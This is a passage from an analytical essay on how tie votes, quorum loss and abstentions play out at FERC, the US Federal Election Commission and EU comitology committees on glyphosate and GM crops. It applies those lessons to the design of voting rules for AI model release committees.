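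Under section 7 of the Natural Gas Act, a company may not build or operate an interstate gas pipeline without a certificate from the Commission, apart from some temporary and emergency exceptions (U.S. Code, *Construction, extension, or abandonment of facilities*). The Commission needs a majority vote to issue the certificate.

| Request | What needs a majority | Result of a 2–2 vote |
|---|---|---|
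| A utility files a new rate (section 205) | Rejecting or suspending it | The new rate takes effect |
| A customer challenges an existing rate (section 206) | Finding it unlawful | The existing rate stays |
| A company applies to build a pipeline (section 7) | Issuing a certificate | The company may not build |

In the terms used for release committees, section 205 is a veto rule and section 7 is an approval rule. The same four commissioners, split two to two, would let the utility's rate take effect but block the pipeline, because opponents need a third vote to stop the rate, while the pipeline company needs a third vote to go ahead.

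The defaults matter even more when FERC cannot vote at all. A resignation in February 2017 left it with two members, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Loss of Quorum at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* explains that this limited its authority to issue orders on projects and rates. Without a quorum, a pipeline company has to wait for the Senate to confirm a new member, while a utility's new rates can take effect when its notice period ends.

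### A pipeline one vote short

The Mountain Valley Pipeline was to carry gas 303 miles from northwestern West Virginia to southern Virginia. The Associated Press (2021) put its cost at $6 billion. The pipeline already had a certificate, but in November 2020 a federal appeals court suspended its permission to cross streams and wetlands under a general permit. The developers asked FERC to amend the certificate so that they could bore under them instead. Hammack (2021) reported that the request covered 69 water bodies along the first 77 miles of the route.

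The commissioners tied 2–2 on 19 January 2021. All five seats were full, but Mark Christie recused himself because he had worked for Virginia's state regulator. According to JD Supra's *In a Rare Rebuke, FERC Fails to Approve Mountain Valley Pipeline's Proposal*, the chairman had put the request on the agenda without realising that Christie would not vote. That is a serious mistake under an approval rule, because a project's supporters gain nothing from calling a vote they cannot win.

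The developers said that three of their requests had tied that day. Their spokeswoman correctly pointed out in WSLS's *Regulators tied up over Mountain Valley Pipeline stream crossings* (2021) that FERC needed a majority to deny a request as well as to approve one, so all three could still be voted on later. But the tie kept the company from boring under the streams just as a denial would have, and a formal denial would at least have given it a decision to challenge in court.

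After the tie, the company continued with the project but changed its proposal. Within weeks it was seeking an individual permit from the US Army Corps of Engineers and a new amendment from FERC, S&P Global reported. Several analysts thought the new permits put the late-2021 completion date in doubt, while the company said the new approach would help it stay on schedule.

Two months later FERC voted on the same pipeline under the opposite default. Environmental groups wanted it to halt work on a 17-mile stretch near a national forest, where an earlier order had let construction resume. FERC refused 3–2, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Mountain Valley Pipeline gets FERC affirmation*. The new chairman, Richard Glick, and Commissioner Allison Clements dissented. They argued in *Chairman Richard Glick and Commissioner Allison Clements Joint Statement* (2021) that the company should not build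 piecemeal while it lacked permission to cross more than 700 streams and wetlands. If Christie had recused himself again and the vote had been 2–2, the earlier order would presumably have stood and work would have continued. The pipeline's opponents therefore needed three votes in March, up from two in January.

### The New England auction and the missing order

New England's grid operator holds a yearly auction in which power stations sell a promise to be available three years later. The auction on 3 February 2014 had too little competition, so the operator's administrative pricing rules set the price. The region's yearly bill for this capacity rose from about $1.2 billion to about $3 billion. The operator filed the results with FERC on 28 February under section 205. The consumer group Public Citizen and the state of Connecticut objected that sellers had used market power, the ability to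 raise prices by holding back supply.

FERC asked the operator for more information in June and received it on 17 July. Sixty-one days later, on 16 September, FERC's secretary announced that the rates had taken effect "by operation of law", meaning the statute had put them into force without a decision by the Commission. One seat was vacant, and the four sitting members had split: two wanted to examine whether the rates were reasonable, and two would have approved them. The chairman thought FERC had no authority to review the results if the operator had followed auction rules that FERC had already approved.

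The objectors asked FERC to reconsider and were told there was nothing to reconsider. They then sued, and lost in the D.C. Circuit's *Public Citizen, Inc. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2016). The D.C. Circuit is the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many cases against agencies. Its reasoning had two steps:

1. The Federal Power Act let people challenge an "order" of the Commission. The Commission acts by majority, so four members who split evenly had not acted, and the secretary's notice merely described what the statute had done.
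2. A court can sometimes review a failure to act, but only if the law required the agency to take a specific step. Section 205 says that FERC "may" suspend a rate, so FERC had not failed to do anything it had to do.

The objectors compared FERC to the Federal Election Commission, whose ties courts review, but the judges replied that the election statute expressly allows a challenge to a failure to act. The judges also noted that the objectors could still file a section 206 complaint. That was a weaker remedy because the objectors would have had to prove the rates unlawful and, by their account, meet a stricter test.

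This left a serious gap in accountability. Customers could have challenged the same rates in court if the commissioners had approved them 3–1, but the 2–2 vote raised their bills without producing an order that a court could review. The judges called the chairman's view of FERC's authority "questionable at best" but had no power to correct it. They quoted an earlier case, "we lack jurisdiction in what may be the hardest cases", and left the remedy to Congress.

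Congress added subsection (g) to section 205 of the Federal Power Act on 23 October 2018. It applies when a rate change takes effect because the commissioners are divided "two against two" through a vacancy, incapacity or recusal, or because FERC lacks a quorum. The failure to act then counts as an order accepting the change, so opponents can ask FERC for a rehearing and, if FERC ties again or lacks a quorum, go to court. Each commissioner must also add a written explanation of their views to the record.

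Congress kept the default but made it open to challenge. The subsection covers only changes filed under section 205, so it gives a company whose pipeline application ends in a tie vote neither an order nor a right to written reasons. Read literally, it also excludes ties that occur because a fifth commissioner is present but abstains out of doubt.

### Two ties in two weeks

FERC tied twice under the new law in the autumn of 2021, when Glick, Clements, Christie and James Danly were its only members. The first tie concerned PJM, which runs the grid for about fifty million people in thirteen states and Washington, D.C. PJM also holds auctions for future capacity. The Sierra Club's *Third Circuit Court of Appeals Upholds Federal Order Enabling Renewable Energy* (2023) estimates that this capacity market costs consumers up to $10 billion a year.

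The dispute was over a minimum price for bids. In December 2019 FERC had voted 2–1 to apply the minimum to almost every state-subsidised power station, to stop their bids pushing prices down. A subsidised wind farm or nuclear plant might then fail to sell its capacity, and consumers would pay for the plant through the subsidy and for a replacement through the auction. On 30 July 2021 PJM filed a much narrower rule. Glick and Clements supported it, and estimated that ignoring the subsidised capacity could cost consumers $3.4 billion by 2030. Christie and Danly thought the new rule was anti-competitive. The 60 days ran out, and on 29 September FERC announced that the rule was in force.

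The second tie was over the Southeast Energy Exchange Market, a platform that matches buyers and sellers of electricity every 15 minutes and uses spare transmission capacity free of charge. Its supporters projected savings of tens of millions of dollars a year. This time Christie and Danly were in favour and Glick and Clements were against. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Commissioners Each Explain Southeast Energy Market Exchange Impasse* (2021) lists points that divided them, including competition and whether FERC should presume that prices agreed on the platform were lawful. The platform's rules took effect on 12 October.

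The two pairs of commissioners had changed sides, and the filing took effect both times. Section 205 therefore favoured whichever companies had filed the change, rather than either pair of commissioners. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy noted in *FERC Deadlocked, SEEM Moves Forward* (2021) that a majority would have had to vote against the platform to stop it. SEIA, the solar industry's trade association, urged the Senate in *FERC Misses the Mark on the Southeast Energy Exchange Market* to fill the fifth seat quickly. The nominee was Willie Phillips, whose resignation left a seat empty again in 2025.

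FERC can in effect extend the 60-day limit by finding a filing incomplete. The utilities first proposed the southeastern platform on 12 February 2021, eight months before it took effect. FERC twice found the filing incomplete, and the 60 days restarted each time the utilities answered. FERC's questions could not defeat the proposal, but they gave its opponents another half a year.

### How the court challenges ended

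Power producers and the utility regulators of Pennsylvania and Ohio challenged the PJM rule. The producers argued that courts must reject an agency decision made without reasons, and that the rule therefore had to be struck down because a tied Commission has no common reasons. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, rejected this argument in *PJM Power Providers Group v. FERC* (2023). If the argument were right, anyone who disliked a rate could cancel it after a tie by suing, which would reverse the default Congress had chosen to keep.

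The judges reviewed the reasons in Glick and Clements's 86-page joint statement as they would a majority's, asking whether they were rational and supported by evidence. They also read the two opposing statements, but did not ask which pair of commissioners was right. The state regulators wanted the court to decide for itself whether the rule was reasonable, but it refused. It upheld the rule on 1 December 2023, in what Utility Dive called the first ruling under the 2018 law.

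At the hearing that January, the judges had suggested that the law might be unconstitutional, according to Law360's *PJM Power Providers Group v. FERC* (2023). They were more measured in their opinion, where they pointed out that two commissioners are already a majority when only three are present. They left open whether a rate could take effect on the views of a single commissioner if FERC had no quorum. The PJM rule's history supports the comparison, since two votes out of three imposed the broad minimum price in 2019 and two out of four were enough to remove it.

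The challenge to the southeastern platform depended on the date the Commission had failed to decide. Opponents had 30 days from then to request a rehearing, but there was no signed or dated order to fix the date. FERC chose 11 October and rejected requests filed on 12 November as two days late. In *Advanced Energy United, Inc. v. FERC* (2023), the D.C. Circuit found that the sixtieth day had been a Sunday and the next day a public holiday, so FERC could have acted until 12 October. The thirtieth day after that was also a holiday, which made the requests timely.

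The court sent the case back to FERC in July 2023 without cancelling the approval, when the platform had already been running for eight months. It did cancel a related order on transmission terms, which FERC had adopted by majority, because FERC had not explained it well enough. Opponents did not persuade the judges in either case to cancel a filing that had taken effect through a tie. Only the PJM case tested the reasons behind a tie, and one case is too few to show how often such reasons would fail.

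The utilities had made twelve related filings, and FERC's notice listed only some of them as having taken effect by default. A commissioner who had voted for the platform objected in a statement published by FERC that all twelve had.

### Written reasons for a release committee

A release committee could copy the duty to explain without copying the rest of the law. After a tie, each member would write a page or two explaining their vote, and whoever supervises the committee would read them. The duty would be most useful under an approval rule, where a tie blocks the launch, because members who must write down their reasons for blocking a model would find it harder to hide bad ones. FERC's duty under section 205 arises only when a tie lets something through, so a company that copies it should also require reasons when a tie blocks a launch.

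There is no sign that the duty prevents ties, since FERC tied twice in two weeks with it in force, but it may have improved what followed. The commissioners published their statements on the southeastern platform on 21 October 2021. On 24 November the utilities, who had already won, proposed amendments that made the platform more transparent and narrowed the presumption that its terms were lawful. FERC approved the amendments unanimously. The statements may have prompted them, but the utilities also faced a lawsuit and could have planned the changes earlier.

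Explanations would have to come sooner for AI. FERC's commissioners explained themselves nine days after the platform's rules took effect, which is partly why the court rejected the power producers' suggestion that such statements exist to encourage compromise. A late explanation is tolerable for electricity rates because FERC can change them later, but it is of little use once people have downloaded a dangerous model. Under a veto rule, the reasons should therefore be due before the launch, early enough for the other members to read them and change their votes.

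Written reasons also need to be read by someone with the power to act on them. No equivalent of section 205(g) lets the public challenge a tied vote on OpenAI's committee, for example, so the most likely readers are the nonprofit's board and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The Third Circuit's test would suit a board well, because it would stop the board from overturning a well-reasoned block when a tie is referred to it. The board could ask only whether the objectors gave a rational explanation based on the test results, so it could overrule a member who blocked a launch out of spite but would have to respect one who read ambiguous evidence cautiously. The same test would give less protection under a veto rule, because the board would have to accept a risky launch whenever its two supporters had a reasonable case.

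Writing out reasons takes time. FERC's commissioners may not hold other jobs, and each can hire a personal staff. The directors on OpenAI's committee are part-time and are not known to have staff of their own. If they had to produce anything like the 86 pages on the PJM rule, company employees would write the reasons, even for members who opposed the company's launch. Short statements in the members' own words would be better evidence of what they thought. The public version might have to leave out details of how a model could help an attacker, but the board should see everything.

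A committee with a veto rule should also write down exactly when its default takes effect and which model versions and products it covers. FERC's lawyers and their opponents spent more than a year and a half arguing over how a Sunday and two public holidays affected the timing of a default.

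## The US Federal Election Commission and its four-vote rule

The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces the civil law on money in US federal elections, has an even number of seats by design. Under the U.S. Code's *Federal Election Commission*, the president appoints six voting members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same party. *Joining the Party* (2025) points out that many other federal commissions have five or seven seats, which lets one party hold a bare majority.

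The FEC needs four votes to open an investigation, adopt a rule, issue an advisory opinion or defend itself in court, according to *Federal Election Commission* (Garrett, 2025). The requirement stays at four even when seats are empty, whereas FERC, the energy regulator, needs only a majority of the members present. Democrats and Republicans have normally held three seats each, so a full commission can do little of importance unless at least one member votes with the other party.

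Congress created the FEC in 1974, after the Watergate scandal. A party that controlled it could have investigated its opponents' campaigns and ignored its own. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Election Commission* (2015) quotes former commissioner Scott Thomas and his assistant, Jeffrey Bowman, who wrote that Congress wanted to keep the Commission from becoming "a vehicle for partisan purposes" and therefore made formal action depend on a "mixed majority".

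### A complaint that ends 3–3

An enforcement case usually starts with a complaint, often from a rival campaign or an advocacy group. The accused can reply, and the FEC's lawyers recommend what to do. The commissioners then vote on whether there is "reason to believe" that somebody broke the law, which opens an investigation if it passes. Later they vote on whether there is probable cause, on any settlement and, if the accused will not settle, on whether to sue. Each step needs four votes, so three commissioners have several chances to stop a case. The accused also has less reason to settle if they expect three commissioners to oppose a lawsuit.

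In 2018 the campaign group End Citizens United filed two complaints about Rick Scott, who was running for the Senate in Florida. From May to December 2017, Scott had chaired New Republican, a super PAC (a group that may spend money on elections but may not give it to candidates). The first complaint alleged that he was already a candidate at the time, had failed to register, and had used the group's resources for his campaign. The second alleged that he had secretly coordinated two of the group's television advertisements.

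The FEC's lawyers recommended finding reason to believe parts of the first complaint. Their only evidence for the second was the timing of the advertisements, so they advised waiting to see what an investigation of the first turned up. On 20 May 2021, according to the FEC, the commissioners split 3–3. There was no investigation, and the Commission voted 5–1 to close the file, so at least two of the three commissioners who had wanted to investigate must have voted to close it. By then the complaints were more than two and a half years old, and Scott was a senator.

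### A question that gets no answer

The same default works against someone who asks the FEC for permission. A candidate who is unsure whether a plan is legal can request an advisory opinion. Anyone who follows a favourable opinion in good faith is safe from penalties. If three commissioners think the plan lawful and three think it unlawful, neither answer has four votes, so the candidate gets no opinion and no protection.

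In 2022 Congressman Eric Swalwell asked whether he could pay for overnight childcare with campaign funds. The Commission agreed that he could when he was campaigning for re-election. But the FEC's *Testimony Before the Committee on House Administration* (2023) records that no answer got four votes on trips to other candidates' events or trips made at the invitation of foreign governments. A 3–3 split would have that result, as would any other vote in which no answer got four.

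An applicant in this position still has some protection from enforcement. If Swalwell had paid for the childcare anyway and somebody had complained, an investigation would also have needed four votes, so any three commissioners who thought the payments lawful could have stopped it. Garrett reports that some campaign lawyers see deadlocks as an opportunity to test the limits of the law, while others think a deadlock leaves the question open. The second view is safer, because the FEC has five years to seek a penalty and its membership can change before then. A failed request for advice therefore harms cautious applicants most, because bolder ones can act as if the FEC had said yes.

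### How often the commissioners deadlock

The FEC calls its more serious enforcement cases "matters under review". The Congressional Research Service found deadlocks in about 13% of those closed in 2008–2009 and in 24.4% of those closed in 2014. The earlier figure came from the FEC's own statistics and the later one from a count of vote tallies, so some of the increase may be due to the difference in method. The FEC does not regularly publish a deadlock rate.

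The rate would be lower if the count included the FEC's separate programme of fixed fines for late and missing financial reports. The FEC closed 4,255 cases through that programme from July 2000 to August 2023, and about 1,500 matters under review through its ordinary process from 2012 to September 2023. Counting only cases that divide the parties would presumably give a rate higher than 24.4%. Critics and defenders can therefore cite different but accurate figures, depending on whether they count all cases or only the ones people care about.

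Even the number of deadlocked cases is an imperfect measure of disagreement. One case can involve several votes, with agreement on some and deadlock on others. Commissioners can also vote the same way while disagreeing about the rule they are applying. In two cases in February 2014, they unanimously found no reason to believe that two political groups had illegally coordinated their activities. Three of them then objected to the FEC regulation that decided the cases, explaining that it did not cover some conduct that was plainly coordination under the statute.

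### Whether the rule works as intended

Critics say the default lets three commissioners block enforcement of the law. Election Law Blog quotes a commissioner who complained that "obstructionist colleagues" blocked most major cases. Other critics say Congress deliberately made the FEC weak. Penalties in 2014 totalled less than $600,000, the lowest since before 2000. That could reflect lax enforcement or, as the Congressional Research Service notes, better compliance.

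Defenders reply that a deadlock can be the right result, because requiring a fourth vote protects the accused from a partisan prosecution when three commissioners think an investigation is unjustified. They also argue that people accept the FEC's decisions because both parties had to support them. A bill introduced in 2015 would have replaced the six members with five and given the chair stronger enforcement powers. That would have made ties less likely, but also given three commissioners the power Congress had wanted to keep from any one party.

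The defenders are right about the purpose, and the rule does treat the parties equally, since three Democrats can block an investigation as easily as three Republicans. But it favors commissioners of either party who read the law narrowly. They win every tie over an investigation, while those who read the law broadly always need another vote. If one party consistently prefers less enforcement, its three members can get much of what they want by voting together, without persuading anyone else or changing any regulations.

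### When courts read the blockers' reasons

Congress expected deadlocks and gave complainants a way to challenge them. A court can declare a dismissal "contrary to law", but it needs reasons to review, and a tied Commission has no shared reasons. Since 1987 the D.C. Circuit has required the commissioners who blocked a case to explain their votes, and it treats their explanation as the Commission's. The Third Circuit later took a similar approach to FERC's tie over the PJM rule.

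An exception for prosecutorial discretion has considerably weakened this review. Like other enforcement agencies, the FEC may decide that a case is not worth the time and money. In Scott's case, the three commissioners who voted against investigating gave legal reasons for dismissing the first complaint, but added that an investigation would be expensive and that the FEC had a large backlog. In *End Citizens United PAC v. Federal Election Commission* (2024), Judge Rao held for the majority that a court cannot review a dismissal that rests even partly on discretion. Judge Pillard dissented from that part of the ruling. The court did review the dismissal of the second complaint, which rested on law and evidence, and upheld it.

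Judges Rao and Millett (2022) had already disagreed about this exception in opposing opinions, written when the court declined to rehear an earlier case. Rao argued that courts should not review how an executive agency uses its enforcement discretion. Millett objected that a minority of an agency could make far-reaching legal rulings and protect them from review with "a fleeting reference to prosecutorial discretion".

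Millett has the better argument about ties. A majority can reasonably decide which cases deserve money, but three of six commissioners have no more authority to set priorities than the other three. Rao's side can answer that three votes are enough to block an investigation because the statute requires four to open one, but that doesn't explain why nobody may examine the reasons for those votes. A judge in *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. FEC* asked whether courts should distinguish a tie from a dismissal by four commissioners, since the fourth vote must come from across party lines and makes partisan abuse less likely. The judge acknowledged that courts have no easy way to do so under the statute.

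In October 2024, the full D.C. Circuit set aside that year's judgment, and it reheard the case in February 2025. According to a news report reposted in End Citizens United's *In the News*, several judges were sceptical of the exception and others questioned whether the group was entitled to sue. More than sixteen months after the hearing, Reason's *What Happened to End Citizens United PAC v. FEC?* reported that the court had still not issued an opinion.

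The FEC also needs four votes to defend itself in court, so when a tie leads to a dismissal, the three commissioners who opposed the dismissal can keep the agency from defending it. The FEC did not defend the Scott dismissals in the district court, so New Republican joined the case and defended them.

Complainants can also sue if the FEC fails to act. The gun-safety group Giffords did so in 2019 over complaints about the National Rifle Association's campaign spending. Giffords won, which allowed it to sue the association's affiliates directly. The D.C. Circuit rejected the association's attempt to undo that judgment on 4 September 2026, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *Giffords v. Federal Election Commission Opinion* (2026). Commissioners who want a case to continue might therefore do better to leave the file open after a tie than to vote to close it.

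### Nineteen months without a quorum

In 2025 the FEC lost its quorum and could no longer vote. One Republican commissioner resigned in January, and President Trump dismissed a Democrat, Ellen Weintraub, who disputed his power to do so. A second Republican left at the end of April, which reduced the Commission to three members. The last Republican left in October. The FEC had lost its quorum three times before, in 2008, 2019 and 2020, but never for longer than about nine months.

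Because the requirement is a fixed number of votes, each vacancy makes blocking easier:

| Commissioners in office | Votes needed to act | Members who can block by withholding their votes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 or fewer | 4, so it cannot act | None needed |

The two remaining commissioners, Shana Broussard and Dara Lindenbaum, could not approve even routine business when they agreed. The FEC's internal rules let a depleted Commission decide administrative matters by majority, but a motion fails if all the votes for it come from one party. Both commissioners are Democrats, so a 2–0 vote in favour fails. Staff continued to publish campaigns' financial reports, and the Justice Department could still prosecute crimes.

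Greenwood (2026) reports in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* that the backlog exceeded 300 enforcement cases by December 2026, and that roughly a third were close to the five-year limit for seeking penalties. The FEC had 198 cases pending in September 2023, when all six seats were filled. Trump did not nominate replacements until February 2026, and the Senate was due to vote on two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, on the evening of 7 December. Former Republican commissioners had urged the Senate to hurry because Democrats, who take control of it in January, could block the nominees "indefinitely" (Greenwood's *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees*).

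If the Senate confirms both, the FEC will have two members from each party and will be able to meet again. But all four will need to agree, so a single commissioner can stop any investigation.

A tie and a missing quorum both leave the accused unpunished, but only a tie gives a court reasons to review. In a tie, six commissioners have considered the case, and the three who blocked it must explain why. Without a quorum, the FEC can't decide anything, so an innocent person may also have to wait months for it to dismiss a complaint. The delay prevents enforcement permanently only if the five-year time limit runs out. The president and the Senate can cause a loss of quorum by leaving seats empty, so people who prefer no enforcement may not need any votes on the Commission.

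### Equal seats for the company and outsiders

An AI company might try to make its release committee fair by giving three seats to managers and three to outside experts, and requiring four votes to act. The two sides would still have unequal power, because the side that prefers the default needs only three votes to keep it. On most launches, people can guess that this will be the managers if four votes are needed to block a release, and the outside experts if four are needed to approve it.

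Vacancies would strengthen the same side. Under a veto rule, a company that appoints the outside experts benefits from leaving their seats empty, because a committee with fewer than four members could never stop a launch. An approval rule gives the company a reason to fill those seats quickly. A company that chooses a veto rule should therefore let someone else appoint the experts, and should suspend launches whenever the committee lacks a quorum.

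The FEC's experience with prosecutorial discretion also suggests that requiring committee members to give written reasons after a tie has limits. If members can avoid review by adding that a delay would cost too much, they will learn to add it every time. Whoever reviews a tied vote should be able to examine the safety reasons even when the members also gave commercial ones.

Congress required four votes for the FEC to act because it feared that a partisan majority might misuse the power to prosecute. For a release committee, the greater risk is usually launching a dangerous model. A company that adopted the four-vote rule for the same reason as Congress would therefore require four votes to release a model rather than to stop one.

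## EU votes on glyphosate and genetically modified crops

When EU governments fall short of the majority they need on a weedkiller or a genetically modified crop, the decision passes to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which can approve the product without their support. The US election regulator, by contrast, takes no action if it falls short of four votes.

### Two committees with opposite defaults

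Under Regulation (EU) No 182/2011, the European Commission submits a draft measure to a committee of representatives from the member states. A Commission official chairs the committee but has no vote. For most important measures, the committee needs a qualified majority of at least 55% of the member states (15 of 27), representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

The Commission must adopt a measure if a qualified majority votes in favour, and may not adopt it if a qualified majority votes against. If neither side reaches a qualified majority, the result is "no opinion".

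If the committee gives "no opinion", the Commission may normally adopt the measure or drop it. But it may not adopt a measure on the health or safety of humans, animals or plants, or one that more than half of the states oppose. In those cases it has two months to offer the committee an amended text, or one month to send the original to an appeal committee. The appeal committee represents the same governments, usually through more senior officials, and uses the same threshold, but a deadlock there has a different effect.

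| Result of the vote on a health or safety measure | First committee | Appeal committee |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified majority in favour | Commission must adopt | Commission must adopt |
| No opinion | Commission may not adopt | Commission may adopt |
| Qualified majority against | Commission may not adopt | Commission may not adopt |

The first committee uses an approval rule, but the appeal committee uses a veto rule, at least when the Commission wants the measure. Because the Commission can take any blocked measure to the appeal committee, the final outcome depends on the veto rule. The EU's legislators kept the approval rule at both stages for one kind of emergency import restriction, which the Commission may not adopt unless the appeal committee votes for it, but not for food or pesticides.

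Until 2011 the Commission had to adopt a measure after a final deadlock. It can now choose whether to adopt it, but under the preamble to the 2011 regulation it should, as far as possible, avoid overriding "any predominant position" against a measure in sensitive fields such as food safety. This is weaker than a veto, and it doesn't help opponents when most governments with doubts abstain.

### The glyphosate renewal

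The EU approval of glyphosate, the active substance in Roundup and many other weedkillers, was due to end in December 2022. EU governments deadlocked twice over a one-year extension, and the Commission decided to grant it anyway, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission will extend authorisation of glyphosate for one year*. The new expiry date was 15 December 2023, and the Commission proposed a further ten years.

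In the first committee, on 13 October 2023, 18 states voted in favour. Austria, Croatia and Luxembourg voted against, and Germany, France, Belgium, Bulgaria, Malta and the Netherlands abstained. Food Ingredients First's *EU glyphosate reauthorization faces roadblock as key countries abstain from vote* (2023) puts the supporters at 55.03% of member states. That must be their share of the EU's population, since 18 of 27 states is 67%. The three opponents have about 3% of the population, which leaves about 42% for the abstainers.

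The appeal committee voted on 16 November. Italy, with about 13% of the EU's population, had by then moved from supporting the renewal to abstaining, as Food Safety News' *EU Commission to renew glyphosate approval after vote deadlock* (2023) shows. The article does not list Bulgaria or Malta among the abstainers, so the table gives a range that covers whether or not these two small states abstained.

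| Position | 13 October | 16 November |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 18 states, 55% of population | 17–19 states, 42–44% |
| Against | 3 states, 3% | 3 states, 3% |
| Abstaining | 6 states, 42% | 5–7 states, 53–55% |

Governments representing more than half of the EU's people therefore took no position on one of its most disputed pesticides. The Commission had put the same text to both committees, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission to authorise glyphosate for a further 10 years*. Concessions might have won over Germany or France, but the Commission had little reason to make them because a second deadlock would let it adopt its own version.

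On the day of the second vote, the European Commission (2023) announced that it now had to decide before glyphosate's approval expired. It relied on safety assessments by the EU's food safety and chemicals agencies, and renewed the approval for ten years with some conditions and restrictions.

The European Commission was not free to let a product's approval lapse by doing nothing, although that should have helped the product's opponents. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) explains that a company applying for an authorisation has a right to an answer within a reasonable time. An EU court had already ruled against the Commission for abandoning an application after a "no opinion" vote. The Commission therefore had to give an answer by the deadline, and because the vote was deadlocked, it could choose which one.

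### The arithmetic of a large abstention

An abstaining state's population counts in the total but not for either side. Germany has about 19% of the EU's people. If it abstains, the other 26 states have 81%, and either side needs states with 65%, about four-fifths of what remains. If France, with 15%, also abstains, about 66% remains, and either side needs almost all of it.

In October 2023, either Germany or France could have secured the renewal by voting for it, since adding its population to the supporters' 55% would have passed the 65% threshold. The other four abstainers could not have done so even together. If all six had voted against, the opponents would have had only nine states and 45% of the population, and the result would still have been "no opinion". For each of these governments, abstaining had the same legal effect as opposing the renewal.

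The abstentions therefore prevented an approval but not a ban. Abstainers can decide the result in both directions only if their votes could complete a majority for either side. If *F*, *A* and *S* are the percentages of the population in favour, against and abstaining, then *F* + *S* and *A* + *S* must both be at least 65, so *F* + *A* + 2*S* must be at least 130. Since the three percentages add up to 100, *S* must be at least 30. By the same calculation, with 27 states and a threshold of 15, at least three states must abstain.

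No single country can meet those conditions, but Germany, France and Belgium, with about 37% of the population, could meet them together. Suppose the other 24 states split into two groups of 12, each with just under 32% of the population. Neither side would come close to winning if the three abstained, but either side would win if they joined it, with 15 states and about 68% of the population.

### Ten crop decisions without a majority

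Deadlock is rare across the EU's committees as a whole. Of the 1,726 opinions they delivered in 2015, only 36, about 2%, were "no opinion". But the European Commission reported in 2017 that the member states had never reached a qualified majority for or against authorising a genetically modified crop or food. The appeal committee also deadlocked in 36 of the 40 cases of all kinds that it heard from 2011 to 2015.

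The pattern continued in 2024. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) lists ten decisions on genetically modified food and feed that the Commission adopted that year, each after "no opinion" in both committees. The decisions covered maize, cotton and oilseed rape. Five authorised new products, four renewed authorisations and one widened an existing one. The committees on health and food safety delivered 1,066 positive opinions on other matters that year and no negative ones, and the ten crop decisions were their only deadlocks.

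The appeal committee also deadlocked on the only other measure it considered that year, and the Commission adopted all 11. In November 2024, the European Parliament passed resolutions against seven of the crop decisions, which had already been in force for weeks or months. Under the 2011 regulation, the Commission must review a measure that Parliament considers beyond the Commission's powers, but may then keep it.

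Although the voting rules make it equally hard to approve or reject a crop, in practice the Commission approves it unless a qualified majority of governments stops it. No such majority had formed by 2017.

### Why a government might abstain

This record makes the Commission's decision easy to predict, which makes abstaining attractive. A government may want farmers to keep using glyphosate but know that many voters want a ban. If it votes in favour, it shares responsibility for the renewal. The Commission will probably renew glyphosate even if the government abstains, and the government can then tell farmers that the product is still legal and tell voters that the Commission made the decision.

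A government that wants a ban has a different reason to abstain. It can see that the opponents will not reach 15 states, so voting against would change nothing and might annoy its farmers. Germany said before the October vote that it could not accept the extension, but then abstained.

Governments may also abstain for reasons other than cynicism. A coalition whose parties disagree may have no position to express, and a minister may honestly find the evidence unclear. Voters cannot easily tell these motives apart, because the EU officially publishes only the totals of an appeal committee vote. Press reports of how each country voted depend on what governments and officials choose to reveal.

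The same temptation could arise in a release committee if managers decide whenever the committee cannot reach a decision. A member who privately favours a risky launch could abstain and let the managers approve it, so as not to have voted for the model if it later causes harm. The company could remove much of the temptation by recording how each member votes, including abstentions, and requiring written reasons for abstaining.

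### The failed attempt to discount abstentions

Jean-Claude Juncker, then the Commission's president, complained in 2016 that the Commission had to decide on glyphosate when governments could not, and said "that is not democracy". The following February the Commission proposed four changes to the appeal committee's procedure:

- Abstaining and absent states would no longer count in the totals, provided that more than half of all member states voted for or against.
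- The chair could call a second appeal meeting, at the level of ministers.
- The EU would publish how each state voted.
- The Commission could ask the Council, where national ministers meet, for a non-binding opinion.

The first change would have turned the 2023 glyphosate deadlock into an approval. Of the 20 to 22 states that voted for or against in November, at least 85% were in favour, and those in favour had about 93% of the voting states' population. The Commission chose to renew glyphosate's approval after the deadlock, but under the changed rule it would have had to. Glyphosate would have stayed on the market either way, but the governments would have been responsible for the decision.

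Governments might also have voted differently once abstaining no longer blocked the renewal. If Germany, France and Italy had opposed it for that reason, neither side would have had 65% and the deadlock would have returned, though voters would at least have known where the three largest countries stood.

The change allowed a small group of states to decide. If only 14 of today's 27 states voted, eight would be enough to meet the 55% requirement, provided they had 65% of the voting states' population. The other 13 could hardly complain if they had chosen to abstain, but a decision by eight of 27 governments would lack the broad support that a qualified majority is supposed to guarantee.

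Verfassungsblog's *No More Blame Game* (2017) defended the Commission's refusal to take sole blame for decisions that member states had helped to make. European Law Blog's *The Proposal to Reform Comitology is Dead. Long Live Comitology!* (2025), published after the proposal had failed, argued that the Commission mainly wanted to shift the blame, and favoured giving Parliament and the Council a veto instead. The Commission's complaint was only half justified. It did have to decide, but since 2011 nothing had forced it to decide in favour, and it wrote the texts on which the governments deadlocked.

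Other objections concerned particular changes. In *Comitology Reform 2017*, Pötzsch supported the new way of counting and the public votes but considered the extra ministerial meeting a needless delay. The Council's lawyers argued that the EU treaties give control over such measures to the member states individually, so the Council could not take part even as an adviser. The Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament called the changes mere tinkering in *Commission proposal would do little for accountability or public health*.

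Parliament voted for amendments by 429 to 85, with 182 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Mechanisms for control by Member States*. But Parliament and the Council never agreed on a final text. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Abstentions in the appeal committee therefore still count as they did in 2023. The European Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025) lists both this proposal and a 2015 plan to let individual countries ban genetically modified food and feed.

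### The AI Act's scientific panel

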